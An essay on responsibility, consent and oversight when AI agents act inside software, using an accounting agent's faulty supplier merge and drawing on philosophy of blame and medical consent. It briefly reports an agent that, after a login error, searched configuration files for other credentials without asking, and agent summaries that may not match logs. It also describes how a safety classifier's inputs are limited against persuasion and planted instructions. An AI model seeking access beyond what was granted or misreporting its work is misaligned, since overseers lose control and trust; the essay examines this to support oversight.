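# Responsibility and consent when AI agents act inside software

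## How an AI agent acts inside software and what its user sees

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions in software. It runs commands, edits files, changes records, sends messages and spends money, often inside programs that people already use for the same work. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning how to make progress on a task, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. The user types in a goal and gets back a result, but may see very little of what happens in between.

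An employer who delegates a bank errand to an assistant gives permission, keeps some watch over the errand, and may have to answer for it if the money goes missing. With an AI agent, it is less clear that the person in charge understands what they are permitting, because the steps can be too many or too technical to follow. This raises the question of whether they can still consent to the agent's actions, oversee them and answer for them. The question concerns the user, who sets the agent to work; the deployer, the organisation that puts it into use; and the provider, the company that makes it.

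### One task from start to finish

Suppose an office manager at a small business uses accounting software with a built-in agent. *Xero Announces New AI Innovations at Xerocon London* (Bramwell, 2026) describes one such agent, which Xero promotes to small businesses for keeping their books clean. The manager's supplier list has become untidy, so the manager types "Remove the duplicate suppliers."

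Two entries on the list read "Calder Services" and "Calder Services 2". One is a cleaning company and the other is a firm of electricians with the same name. The agent merges the entries, and a few weeks later the electricians ask why nobody has paid them.

According to Intuit's *Merge duplicate suppliers*, a help page for the accounting program QuickBooks, a merge moves past transactions to the supplier that the user keeps and makes the other one inactive. To get the lost profile back, the user must recreate it by hand. If the manager's software works the same way and pays each bill into the bank account on the remaining record, the electricians' money has gone into the cleaners' account.

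The agent had other instructions besides the manager's sentence. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, which does the reasoning; a harness, which is the instructions and guardrails the model operates under; the tools it can use; and the environment it runs in. Anthropic gives the example of an expenses agent whose harness contains a rule to flag anything over $100. A harness for accounting software might contain a rule that matching names suggest a duplicate, but the manager would see only the words they typed.

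Next the model produces a plan. Reid and colleagues use words like "plans" for patterns of output, without implying human-like understanding or intent. Some products show the plan, and *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) includes examples that let the user edit it before anything runs. Others show much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation for 30 agents, found that 10 provide the model's written reasoning and a detailed trace, which is the record of an agent's steps. Another 6 show summarised reasoning without the detailed steps. For many of the agents that businesses use to automate office work, the Index could not establish whether anyone can monitor an individual run. The manager's agent is closest to this group.

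To carry out the plan, the model writes requests known as tool calls, such as a search for suppliers with similar names. The harness carries out each request and returns the result to the model. The manager might see one line for a whole batch of tool calls, such as "Compared 214 supplier records." That line doesn't show which details the agent compared, which matters here because the agent compared names and ignored tax numbers.

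People who use agents every day disagree about how much detail the display should show. In early 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to show summary lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of the names of the files. Developers objected, according to *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, because they relied on the names for security checks and for noticing early when the agent was making a mistake. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a more detailed display mode would still show the full file paths. In another post he explained that a setting hides the model's thinking from the screen "since most people don't look at it", which may well be true but doesn't address what the others lose.

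Users find an agent's work harder to follow when the agent hands parts of it to subagents, which run in parallel. Anthropic concedes that such work is no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that "you can't really perceive" what subagents are doing or what instructions they use.

An agent needs editing rights to merge suppliers in QuickBooks, just as a person does, and in the simplest arrangement it gets them by working through its user's own login. The manager probably agreed to this on a set-up screen months earlier. If the software stores the merge under the manager's name, nobody reading the history later can tell the manager's edits from the agent's. An agent can also seek more access than its user gave it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that ran into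 a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking anyone.

There may be a check before an action takes effect, often a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that one action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that agents that work through a command line ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. A supplier merge is neither a login nor a payment, although it can redirect payments. Six of the 30 agents in the index can run with no human involvement during the task after an event, such as a new email, triggers them.

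The accounting software then returns a result to the agent, perhaps just the word "success", without showing the transactions that moved from one firm to the other. Participants in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) had a similar difficulty. They liked seeing an agent's work in separate steps, which made it easier to verify, but they could not see the underlying computation or how data moved through the sheet. One noted that the agent never explained "why it chose that [specific] option" when there were several.

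Finally, the user sees the summary, "I found and merged 14 duplicate suppliers." The model writes this sentence, and it may not match the log. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 software practitioners, 62.6% had doubts about the actions agents claimed to be taking, yet 73.0% believed they fully understood agents' behaviour. These answers are consistent if respondents meant that they understood what they could observe, which is roughly how several interviewees put it. An office manager has less information for judging the summary than these respondents, most of whom check the agent's changes themselves.

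### Three interfaces for the same merge

How much of this the manager sees depends on the interface. The simplest design shows a prompt before every command. Claude Code does this by default, and also asks before every file write, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In the accounting software, the manager might see a prompt to approve changing the display name of supplier 1187 from "Calder Services 2" to "Calder Services".

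One version of Intuit's *Merge duplicate suppliers* gives this same procedure for a merge: change one supplier's display name to match the other's, save, and select Yes. The manager would have seen the action that did the damage, but because it looks like a tidy-up, could have allowed it in good faith. Refusals are also unlikely in general, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of prompts.

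Another design requires only one approval, for a whole plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can review and edit the plan before the agent carries it out, and can still intervene later. The manager might read: "Find suppliers with matching names. Merge each pair into the more recently active record. Report the result." This plan states the faulty method in plain English, so a manager who remembers the electricians could catch it. But it doesn't show the pair itself, because the agent hasn't searched the list yet.

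The remaining design takes a goal and relies on automatic checks, so the manager can type the sentence and go to lunch. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, judges the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationale cannot affect the classifier's decision, and removes the results of earlier tool calls because an attacker could plant instructions there. In the supplier list example, the classifier would receive the word "duplicate" and the merge command, but not the two tax numbers that prove the firms are different.

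When the checker refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach. A person is notified only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. The manager could therefore return to a summary that mentions no problems and never learn that the checker had blocked two earlier attempts.

Such a checker might stop the merge. One action that Anthropic designed auto mode to block came from an agent whose user had said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. But Anthropic also examined the dangerous actions that its classifier let through. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but then wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A checker could easily make the same mistake with "Remove the duplicate suppliers", which permits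 merging only duplicates, and these two firms are not duplicates.

The effect of an agent's misjudgement also depends on the accounting program. Sage Intacct's *Delete or deactivate vendors* states that users cannot merge duplicate suppliers, only deactivate them. The same misjudgement in Sage Intacct would take the electricians off the lists but would not mix their transactions with the cleaners'.

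### Legibility and auditability

Legibility is how well a particular person can understand, from what they are shown, what an agent is doing, why, and what effects it is likely to have. It is one of ten principles in a report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under this principle, the agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning should be explained in terms that deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders can understand.

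Auditability, a separate principle in the same document, requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. A log entry with two supplier numbers, a time and the word "success" may be all an auditor needs, but it would mean nothing to the manager. Conversely, a plan can be clear on screen and then be lost because the software never saved it. Even a provider may be unable to investigate a failure. Anthropic's engineers could look into some failed sessions only by opening the closed-off environment in which the agent had worked. Because that environment often held the user's data too, they in effect could not debug the failure.

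The Consensus lists several audiences together, but a display that is clear to one may not be clear to another. An accountant might recognise the change of display name as a merge when the manager would not. The electricians, whose money is at stake, see no display. They may not even know that an agent is involved, since 21 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

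It also matters when the user sees what the agent did. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people who build multi-agent systems valued step-by-step traces less for continuous viewing than for going back to pinpoint where something happened. Such a trace would help the manager find the missing payment, but it would not have helped prevent the problem.

Legibility depends on what the user wants to know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists questions a user may have: what the agent is doing now, why it made a decision, which tools it used and with what inputs, where to intervene, and whether the action can be undone. "Merging suppliers, 9 of 14" shows progress clearly, but it doesn't show that reversing a merge means rebuilding a profile by hand.

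Showing the user everything an agent does would not solve this. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) uses the term "process transparency" for the way an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states, and notes that more visibility requires more attention and effort from the user. Some people also don't want to see everything. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that can act on their own, describes a user who rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, out of respect for its privacy, but intervened at once when it disclosed her occupation on a public forum.

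### Permission and responsibility

When the manager typed the instruction, they gave the agent an authorisation, which is a grant of power to act on their behalf. Its scope is the set of actions it covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The manager's login allowed the merge, but the manager did not intend it.

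Consent is permission that makes it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The manager can consent to an agent reading the manager's own messages, but not on behalf of the electricians, who gave no permission and bore the loss. Whether clicking "Allow" counts as consent even from the person who clicks is a question for theories of consent.

Oversight means watching an agent's work with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. A user can authorise work and then oversee none of it, as the manager who went to lunch did. A manager who watches every step still isn't overseeing the agent if they don't recognise a merge or if the software gives them no way to stop the agent. The Index found 4 agents that act autonomously without any documented way to stop them.

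"Who is responsible?" can also mean several things. It can be a question about what caused the missing payment, which has many causes: the manager's loose instruction, the agent's comparison of names, the employer's choice to switch the agent on, and the provider's design of the prompt. Causing a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. They must also be at fault and, on most accounts, have been suitably aware of what they were doing, or should have been.

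Answerability is an obligation to explain the harm to the people it affected and respond to them, even if no one was at fault. The electricians can reasonably expect an explanation from the business even if everyone there behaved sensibly. Liability is exposure to blame, punishment or the duty to pay. It can also arise without fault, since the business might have to pay the electricians' bill a second time even if nobody in the office deserves blame.

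One standard of visibility may not serve every purpose. An accountant who saw a prompt clear enough for accountants might be to blame, while a manager who saw the same prompt might be excused. A log that nobody could read at the time might still let the business give the electricians an honest answer. What must be visible, to whom and when, for the manager's authorisation to cover the merge, for a permission to count as consent, for watching to amount to oversight, and for someone to deserve the blame, owe the explanation or bear the cost?

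## What a person must know to be responsible for an act

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if they had enough control over what they did (the control condition) and were suitably aware of what they were doing (the knowledge condition, or epistemic condition). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers long thought the control condition was the interesting one, and recognized only in the last twenty years or so how much trouble the knowledge condition can cause by itself.

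AI agents raise problems with both control and knowledge. An office manager may lack the control to stop an agent from merging two supplier records, or may be able to stop the agent but not know that it is merging them.

### The button and the prompt

In the Encyclopedia's main example, John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Even if John pressed it freely and had no good reason to harm her, he may not be to blame unless he was aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and his alternatives.

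Now suppose the manager sees the display name change that merges the two Calders as a raw command, `PATCH /vendors/1187 {"DisplayName": "Calder Services"}`. The manager, who can't read commands, presses "Allow", and the electricians go unpaid.

To be responsible, John must be aware of his act under a suitable description. He must know that he is starting a treadmill with someone on it, not only that he is pressing a button. If he took the button for a light switch, or didn't see Mary, he seems to have an excuse, unless the mistake was his fault. The manager's case looks similar so far, since they knew they were letting the agent do something to the supplier list, but not that they were merging two firms.

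But John has a false belief about the button, while the manager may have no belief at all about what the command does. Someone who mistakes a button for a light switch has no reason to pause. A manager faced with an unreadable command is more like someone faced with an unlabelled button, who knows they are guessing. A friendlier prompt, such as "Tidy up the name of supplier 1187?", could give the manager a better excuse, because it gives them a definite but mistaken idea of the act, like John's.

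Philosophers disagree about what awareness of moral significance involves. Some think John must believe that what he is doing is wrong. Others think he need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as that it will hurt Mary, whatever he thinks of them morally. The manager lacks this awareness on either view, because they don't know that the command will send the electricians' money to the cleaners. The dispute would matter more for a user who knew that an agent was copying a customer's private messages and saw nothing wrong with it.

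Philosophers also disagree about how specific John's awareness of the consequences must be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think he must have believed that Mary could break an arm. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a more general belief, such as that someone might get hurt. The manager's responsibility could depend on which standard is right. Someone who can't read the command couldn't foresee that electricians would go unpaid, but anyone might think that an agent editing supplier records could damage those records. However, if believing that something might go wrong counts as foresight, everyone foresees every harm, and the requirement no longer excuses anyone.

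Neil Levy holds that people are to blame only if they believed they had other options and understood what those options meant. The manager could see "Deny" next to "Allow" but did not know whether pressing "Deny" would protect a supplier or leave the job half finished. Carolina Sartorio rejects the requirement and holds that a person can be to blame even if they know they could not have done otherwise, provided that knowledge plays no part in their deliberation.

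Many philosophers conclude that the knowledge condition requires only true belief, not knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who poisons his wife's tea with arsenic. The chemist who sold it to him is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so although Dorfman believes it is arsenic, he has no good grounds for this and doesn't strictly know it. He seems just as much to blame as if he had known. If true belief is enough, a user who correctly believes on thin evidence that an agent is deleting a colleague's files, and lets it continue, can't be excused on the grounds that they didn't know.

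### The regress argument

Ignorance doesn't always excuse a person from blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a pilot who begins take-off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still while it is on the ground. She doesn't know the lock is on, but she is still to blame if her ignorance is her own fault. Her blame is then derivative, meaning it rests on an earlier fault.

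Zimmerman turned this ordinary thought into a startling argument in 1997, and Rosen and Levy have defended versions of it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. Nobody can choose at will what to believe, so blame for ignorance must rest on something the person did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading a sign.
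3. The earlier act has to meet the knowledge condition too. Either the person knew it was wrong, or they were ignorant of that, and the argument returns to step 1.
4. The chain can therefore end only in an act that the person consciously believed, at the time, to be wrong all things considered.
5. Such acts are rare, or at least very hard to identify, so most blame for ignorant wrongdoing is unjustified.

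Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement in this way akrasia. Zimmerman and Levy stress that it is rare at the start of these chains, since people seldom skip a precaution while thinking they ought to take it. Rosen worries that it is hard to identify, because someone who lies to their partner while believing they shouldn't looks just like someone who has convinced themselves that this small lie is fine. William FitzPatrick replies that guilt, shame and attempts at concealment are often good evidence that a person knew they were doing wrong.

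The manager merged the firms unwittingly, so under this argument, whether they are to blame depends on why they didn't know what they were doing. Perhaps they had skipped the guide that explains the agent's commands. They probably didn't believe that skipping it was wrong, but were busy and thought it would be fine. Unless this resulted from something they had done earlier while knowing it was wrong, the argument implies that they are blameless, and so is nearly everybody who has pressed "Allow" without understanding it.

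### Is switching off the prompts a benighting act?

In 1983, Holly Smith called the earlier fault in step 2 a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that what they later do is wrong. For example, John might have thrown away the fitness centre's operating booklet unread, or ignored a caution sign above the button.

Derivative blame can rest on a user's turning off an agent's permission prompts only if the user had direct control over turning them off, doing so caused the later ignorance, it was wrong all things considered, and the user was to blame for it.

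Control is easy to establish because the user turned the prompts off. Causation is harder to establish and depends on what the prompts would have shown. If the manager couldn't read them, turning them off took away no knowledge. With the prompts on, the manager would have pressed "Allow" on the merge and been just as ignorant. If the prompts had shown the two firms' tax numbers side by side, turning them off would have kept the manager from seeing the one fact that mattered. Turning off the same prompts could therefore be a benighting act, meaning one that causes the person's later ignorance, for an accountant who understands the commands but not for a manager who doesn't.

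Rosen holds that people have duties to inform themselves, such as by gathering evidence or asking for advice. These duties plausibly grow with the stakes. Letting an agent sort a music library unwatched wrongs nobody, but letting it handle other people's payments that way might. If an automatic checker replaces the prompts, a user may also reasonably think they have swapped one safeguard for another.

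Miller explains in *The Epistemic Condition* that derivative blame usually requires the later wrong to have been a reasonably foreseeable result of the earlier fault. Vargas objects with the case of "Jeff the Jerk", a teenager who makes himself insensitive to become popular and is unwittingly rude to someone years later. Jeff seems to blame for that particular rudeness even though he couldn't have foreseen it as a teenager. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he could have foreseen that type of outcome. Similarly, a user who turns off prompts can foresee that the agent will at some point change a record they would have wanted to check. Miller has argued that if blameless ignorance excuses at all, derivative blame must meet the stricter test of actual foresight, because people can blamelessly fail to foresee what was foreseeable.

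Often the user doesn't choose whether the prompts appear. The provider sets the default, and the deployer may change it for the whole office. Smith's concept of a benighting act covers people who leave themselves ignorant, so a manager whose employer turned the prompts off has not performed one. If anyone is at fault for the manager's ignorance, it is whoever decided what the manager would see.

### Replies to the regress argument

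Most philosophers think the regress argument contains a mistake, because it would excuse too many people. They disagree about where the mistake is, and their answers lead to quite different conclusions about the manager's responsibility.

The mildest reply is to relax what counts as awareness. Zimmerman requires the belief that the act is wrong to be occurrent, or consciously in mind, because he thinks a belief can't figure in a person's reasons for acting unless they are thinking about it. Ishtiyaque Haji, Rik Peels and others say a dispositional belief, which the person holds without thinking of it at the time, is enough. Someone who goes to the park because they need a break may also be going partly because friends tend to gather there, without having that thought. In Haji's example, Tara is to blame for drinking a third gin and tonic that she believes she shouldn't drink, even though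 that belief doesn't cross her mind. Levy argued in 2009 that a dispositional belief is not enough, because we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could reach by explicit reasoning, and nobody can reason explicitly from a belief they aren't thinking of. He later accepted that it can be enough.

Suppose the manager has paid both Calders for years and approves the plain-English plan, "Merge each pair", without thinking of the two electricians. If the manager believed all along that combining their accounts would be a mistake, Haji could hold the manager responsible. That belief would not make the manager responsible for approving the unreadable command, because the manager could not connect it to the text on the screen.

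Others require only a belief that the act might be wrong or risky. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty is blameless, because people ought to hold back when they might do serious harm. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless think that awareness of a risk can be enough. These views seem to count against anyone who presses "Allow" on a line they know they can't read. But not understanding a command is different from thinking it might hurt someone. The manager can't read the accounting program's code either, and nobody thinks they should stop using it. Whether the manager was really aware of a risk depends on things like whether earlier approvals had gone wrong.

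FitzPatrick thinks the chain can end in a bad habit of mind, without any conscious wrongdoing. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes his methods are fair and brushes off every challenge to them. FitzPatrick blames Potter for his ignorance because he could have done better but was too arrogant or lazy. A manager who never wondered what the agent's commands did, out of incuriosity, might be to blame in the same way, on a smaller scale. Levy objects that Potter sees no reason to change, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. I doubt this objection applies to the manager, who could easily agree that supplier records matter and still be too lazy to ask what the commands did.

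George Sher, Randolph Clarke and others drop the requirement of awareness. They hold that a person can be directly to blame for an act if they should have been aware and could have been, given their evidence, abilities and situation. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She bore the dog no ill will, and leaving it for a few minutes had never caused trouble before, yet she seems to be at fault. Miller points out that the abilities people rely on to stay aware fail even in careful people, sometimes through bad luck, and that blaming them for this may be unfair.

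The manager who approves the plain-English plan and forgets the electricians is in much the same position as Alessandra. The unreadable command is different, because the manager could not have learned what it did by paying closer attention, only by investigating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates expecting people to notice something from expecting them to investigate it. Sher and Clarke's approach relies on noticing, so it excuses the manager for not recognising the merge but leaves open whether they should have asked someone.

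Other replies build on P. F. Strawson's idea that blame responds to how much regard a person shows for others. Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert argue that a slaveholder who beats a slave is to blame for the beating, whether or not he thinks slavery is wrong, because it shows contempt. Most philosophers who take this view still require a person to be aware of the facts, so they would excuse a manager who cared about the suppliers but misunderstood the command. Angela Smith goes further and argues that even forgetting a friend's birthday can show a lack of care. She could blame a manager who approves everything because any loss will fall on somebody else.

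Miller combines fairness with regard for others, and discusses a case similar to the manager's. Tamias keeps the books for a shipping company that secretly traffics people. In one version, nothing in his work hints at this, and he is blameless. In another, he notices odd entries, suspects smuggling, and pushes the thought away. He is then to blame, though less than if he had known the truth. For Miller, what others could reasonably expect of Tamias determines whether he is to blame, and the disregard he showed, given what he was aware of, affects how much he is to blame.

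This account seems the most useful for permission prompts because it allows for partial understanding. A manager who had seen the agent damage one supplier's record and kept pressing "Allow" would resemble the suspicious Tamias. They would deserve some blame for the missing payment, but less than a manager who recognised the electricians' account and merged it anyway.

### The responsibility gap

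If the manager has an excuse, it may be that nobody is to blame. A responsibility gap is a harm that a machine causes and for which no person is morally responsible. The term goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the operating manual. A manual passes control of a machine from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do, and responsibility passes with control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

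Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the maker. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the maker nor anyone in the building could have predicted it. Programmers can't read what a neural network has stored; they can only test how it behaves. People also can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them. The office manager is in a similar position, since no manual could list everything an agent might do when told to "Remove the duplicate suppliers".

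Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were surrendering. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could neither predict nor control what it chose. The commander who sent it didn't control its choice either. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to bear responsibility. He concludes that it would be wrong to use them in war. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, raise a similar worry about AI agents that take complex actions with little supervision, particularly if the agents are reckless.

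These arguments mix a lack of knowledge with a lack of control. Matthias and some of the philosophers in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy count knowing the facts as part of having control. But a display that people can't understand needs a different remedy from a machine that they can't stop, so it helps to separate the two problems.

Matthias's point about the legibility of neural networks matters less to the manager than it may seem. John doesn't need to know how the button is wired, only that it starts a treadmill and that Mary is on it. Likewise, the manager needs to know that two firms with different tax numbers are about to become one. The software could show this even if nobody could explain why the model picked that pair. The machine's better information is also a problem of knowledge, and a better display could reduce it. Speed is a problem of control, because even a perfectly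 clear description of the merge is no use if the merge is over before anyone can read it.

Sparrow's argument about the commander rests on control alone. He accepts that if the weapon were merely unpredictable, the officer who ordered its use would be responsible for its errors, just as he would be for long-range artillery shells that went astray. Sparrow argues that the officer is not responsible when the weapon chooses its own targets, and making its reasoning easy to follow would not change that.

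When an agent stops and waits for "Allow", the manager can refuse, so Sparrow's step about the commander doesn't apply. The remaining problem is illegibility. Sparrow touches on it with the example of a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to judge which aircraft are hostile when deciding whether to fire. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. When an agent runs without prompts and the user can't stop it, both lack of control and illegibility are problems.

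Some philosophers deny that there is a gap even when nobody controls the machine's particular choice. A commander who can't decide which target the weapon hits still decides whether to send it, and so controls a risk. On this view the commander is responsible for taking that risk. The manager likewise decided whether to let an agent change the supplier list. This answers the argument from control well, but it assumes the person had some idea of the risk. A manager who believed the agent could only suggest changes would not have knowingly taken the risk that it would make one.

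There are other ways to deny or shrink the gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI doesn't cause a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that the two sides often talk past each other because they assume different things about what responsibility is. *Uncovering the gap* proposes that the problem is an older one, in which either so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any individual responsible, or the group itself has to be responsible.

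Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the trouble with AI is too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, not blame. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who drives carefully but, through bad luck, kills a child. The driver still owes the parents an account of what happened and some acknowledgement of his part in it.

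To explain why someone blameless would owe anything, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when a person fails to do it. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had an obligation to avoid hitting pedestrians, and since he failed to meet it, answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

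Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds up the car whenever the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors register a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up and skids. Neither Carol's software nor Dan's tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan must both answer for it. Testers, regulators and the designers of the display that was supposed to keep Dan informed may have to answer for it too.

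This kind of responsibility doesn't depend on foresight, so an illegible command doesn't remove it. The manager contributed to the missing payment and had a duty to take care with suppliers' records, so they owe the electricians an answer even if they could not have understood the command. The answer can be short, because Kiener doesn't require a detailed explanation. "I approved it, and I didn't realise it would merge your accounts" would be a start.

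A critic could object that Kiener doesn't address the original worry, which was that nobody would be to blame. Kiener replies that a lack of blame is a gap only if blame is needed, and that good practices of answering for harm might make it unnecessary, although blame can still be fitting when an inquiry finds fault. This reply is persuasive for an honest mistake with a supplier list but less so for Sparrow's bombing, where the relatives of the dead may want more than explanations from a series of people who are not to blame.

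Kiener admits that abundance creates its own dilemma, because it isn't practical to call everyone to account and it is unjust to pick out a few people arbitrarily. In the accounting office, the people who might have to answer include the manager, the employer who switched the agent on, the engineers who built it and the designers of the prompt. The manager would be the easiest to pick out, because their name is on the change.

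## When a permission counts as consent

An office manager who presses "Allow" on a command they can't read may have a good excuse if the electricians go unpaid as a result. But the same ignorance may mean that the manager's click didn't give permission. The business would then have a complaint against whoever treated the click as consent.

### The conditions of valid consent

Theories of consent come largely from medicine, where a patient's permission makes the difference between an operation and an assault. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) gives the five elements that writers on medical ethics usually list. The patient must be competent to decide, be told the relevant facts, understand them, choose voluntarily, and actually consent, for example by signing a form.

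The manager is a competent adult and probably chose voluntarily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. A prompt that halts the job until the manager answers isn't such a threat, though an employer's hint that people who keep pressing "Deny" will soon lose their jobs comes closer. An unreadable prompt puts the remaining conditions, disclosure and understanding, at risk.

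Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish two things that people call informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises something with substantial understanding and without others controlling the choice. The other is approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A sixteen-year-old may understand an operation thoroughly and choose it freely when the hospital's rules don't let her consent, and an adult may satisfy the rules by signing a form she doesn't understand at all. Doctors have sometimes overlooked authorisation altogether. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment when explaining what informed consent meant to them.

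Permission software applies institutional rules, so a click on "Allow" releases the command regardless of what the person who clicked it understood. The software can also fail to register a refusal. Suppose the manager turned on automatic merging months ago and now types "leave the two Calders alone". Morally, they have refused this merge, but the software may still treat it as approved.

### What a surgical patient has to understand

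Suppose a patient agrees to have her gallbladder removed without knowing how the surgeon will seal the ducts, or even that there are ducts. Hardly anyone thinks this invalidates her consent. An AI company could argue that its users likewise agree to a result and leave the technique to the agent. Whether that argument holds depends on what the patient did have to understand for her consent to be valid.

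Beauchamp and Faden's answer is fairly demanding. The patient must understand the material information, including the risks a reasonable patient needs to know to choose among the alternatives. She would have to understand that she will lose an organ, that surgeons sometimes injure the tissue around it, and that she could wait, but she wouldn't have to know about the ducts.

Many people don't reach even this standard. Millum and Bromwich (2021) report in *Informed Consent* that studies of participants in medical research show variable and often poor understanding of the risks, and even of the fact that a treatment is experimental. Dougherty (2020) describes the resulting dilemma in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*. If patients must understand what doctors disclose, malpractice is widespread. If no realistic reform could make them understand it, insisting on understanding would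 deprive people of valuable treatment.

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, avoid the dilemma by requiring less of the person who consents. That person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other person proposes to do. Consent moves a boundary between two people, so both must understand the new boundary in the same way. If a doctor asks to "draw" a patient's blood and the patient thinks she wants to sketch it, his agreement doesn't allow her to use a needle.

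Millum and Bromwich discuss a hard case in which Vincent agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor means a much larger one, which Vincent would have refused. Millum and Bromwich think whether he consented depends on how general his idea of a needle was. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented to the large one, however much it surprised him. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, while the doctor meant only the large kind, they failed to communicate and he consented to nothing.

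They leave risks off their list because they explain the duty to disclose risks in another way. A doctor controls a patient's decision if he knows of a risk, has reason to think it would matter to the patient, and doesn't mention it. That control invalidates the patient's consent. There is no such control if nobody knows of the risk. So the doctor must mention such a risk if he knows of it, but the patient's consent can be valid even if the patient doesn't take it in.

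A doctor who notices that her patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if she has hidden nothing. Millum and Bromwich can say that she owes him the explanation as his doctor, but that his consent would have been valid without it. This answer is plausible for doctors but harder to accept for software companies, which may not owe their customers the same care.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill also argue that more specific consent isn't always better, and they add that consent can't be fully specific. They treat consent as a way of waiving particular rights and obligations for a particular purpose, and emphasize communication that is intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest.

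The gallbladder patient passes these modest tests. She knew that a surgeon would cut into her abdomen and remove her gallbladder, which is the part of the operation that nobody may do without her permission. The manager who sees `PATCH /vendors/1187` doesn't pass, because the manager knows that they are giving permission and how to give it, but not what they are permitting. The friendlier prompt, "Tidy up the name of supplier 1187?", is no better, because it leaves the manager in the same position as Vincent when he pictured the thin needle. Neither click counts as consent, even on an undemanding theory.

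The comparison with surgery would hold for a better prompt, such as "Combine these two suppliers' accounts, so that both firms' bills are paid into one bank account?" The manager could agree to that without knowing what a PATCH request is. Mateescu similarly argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that users don't need to understand an agent's technical architecture, but must be able to tell what it did, under whose authority and for what purpose.

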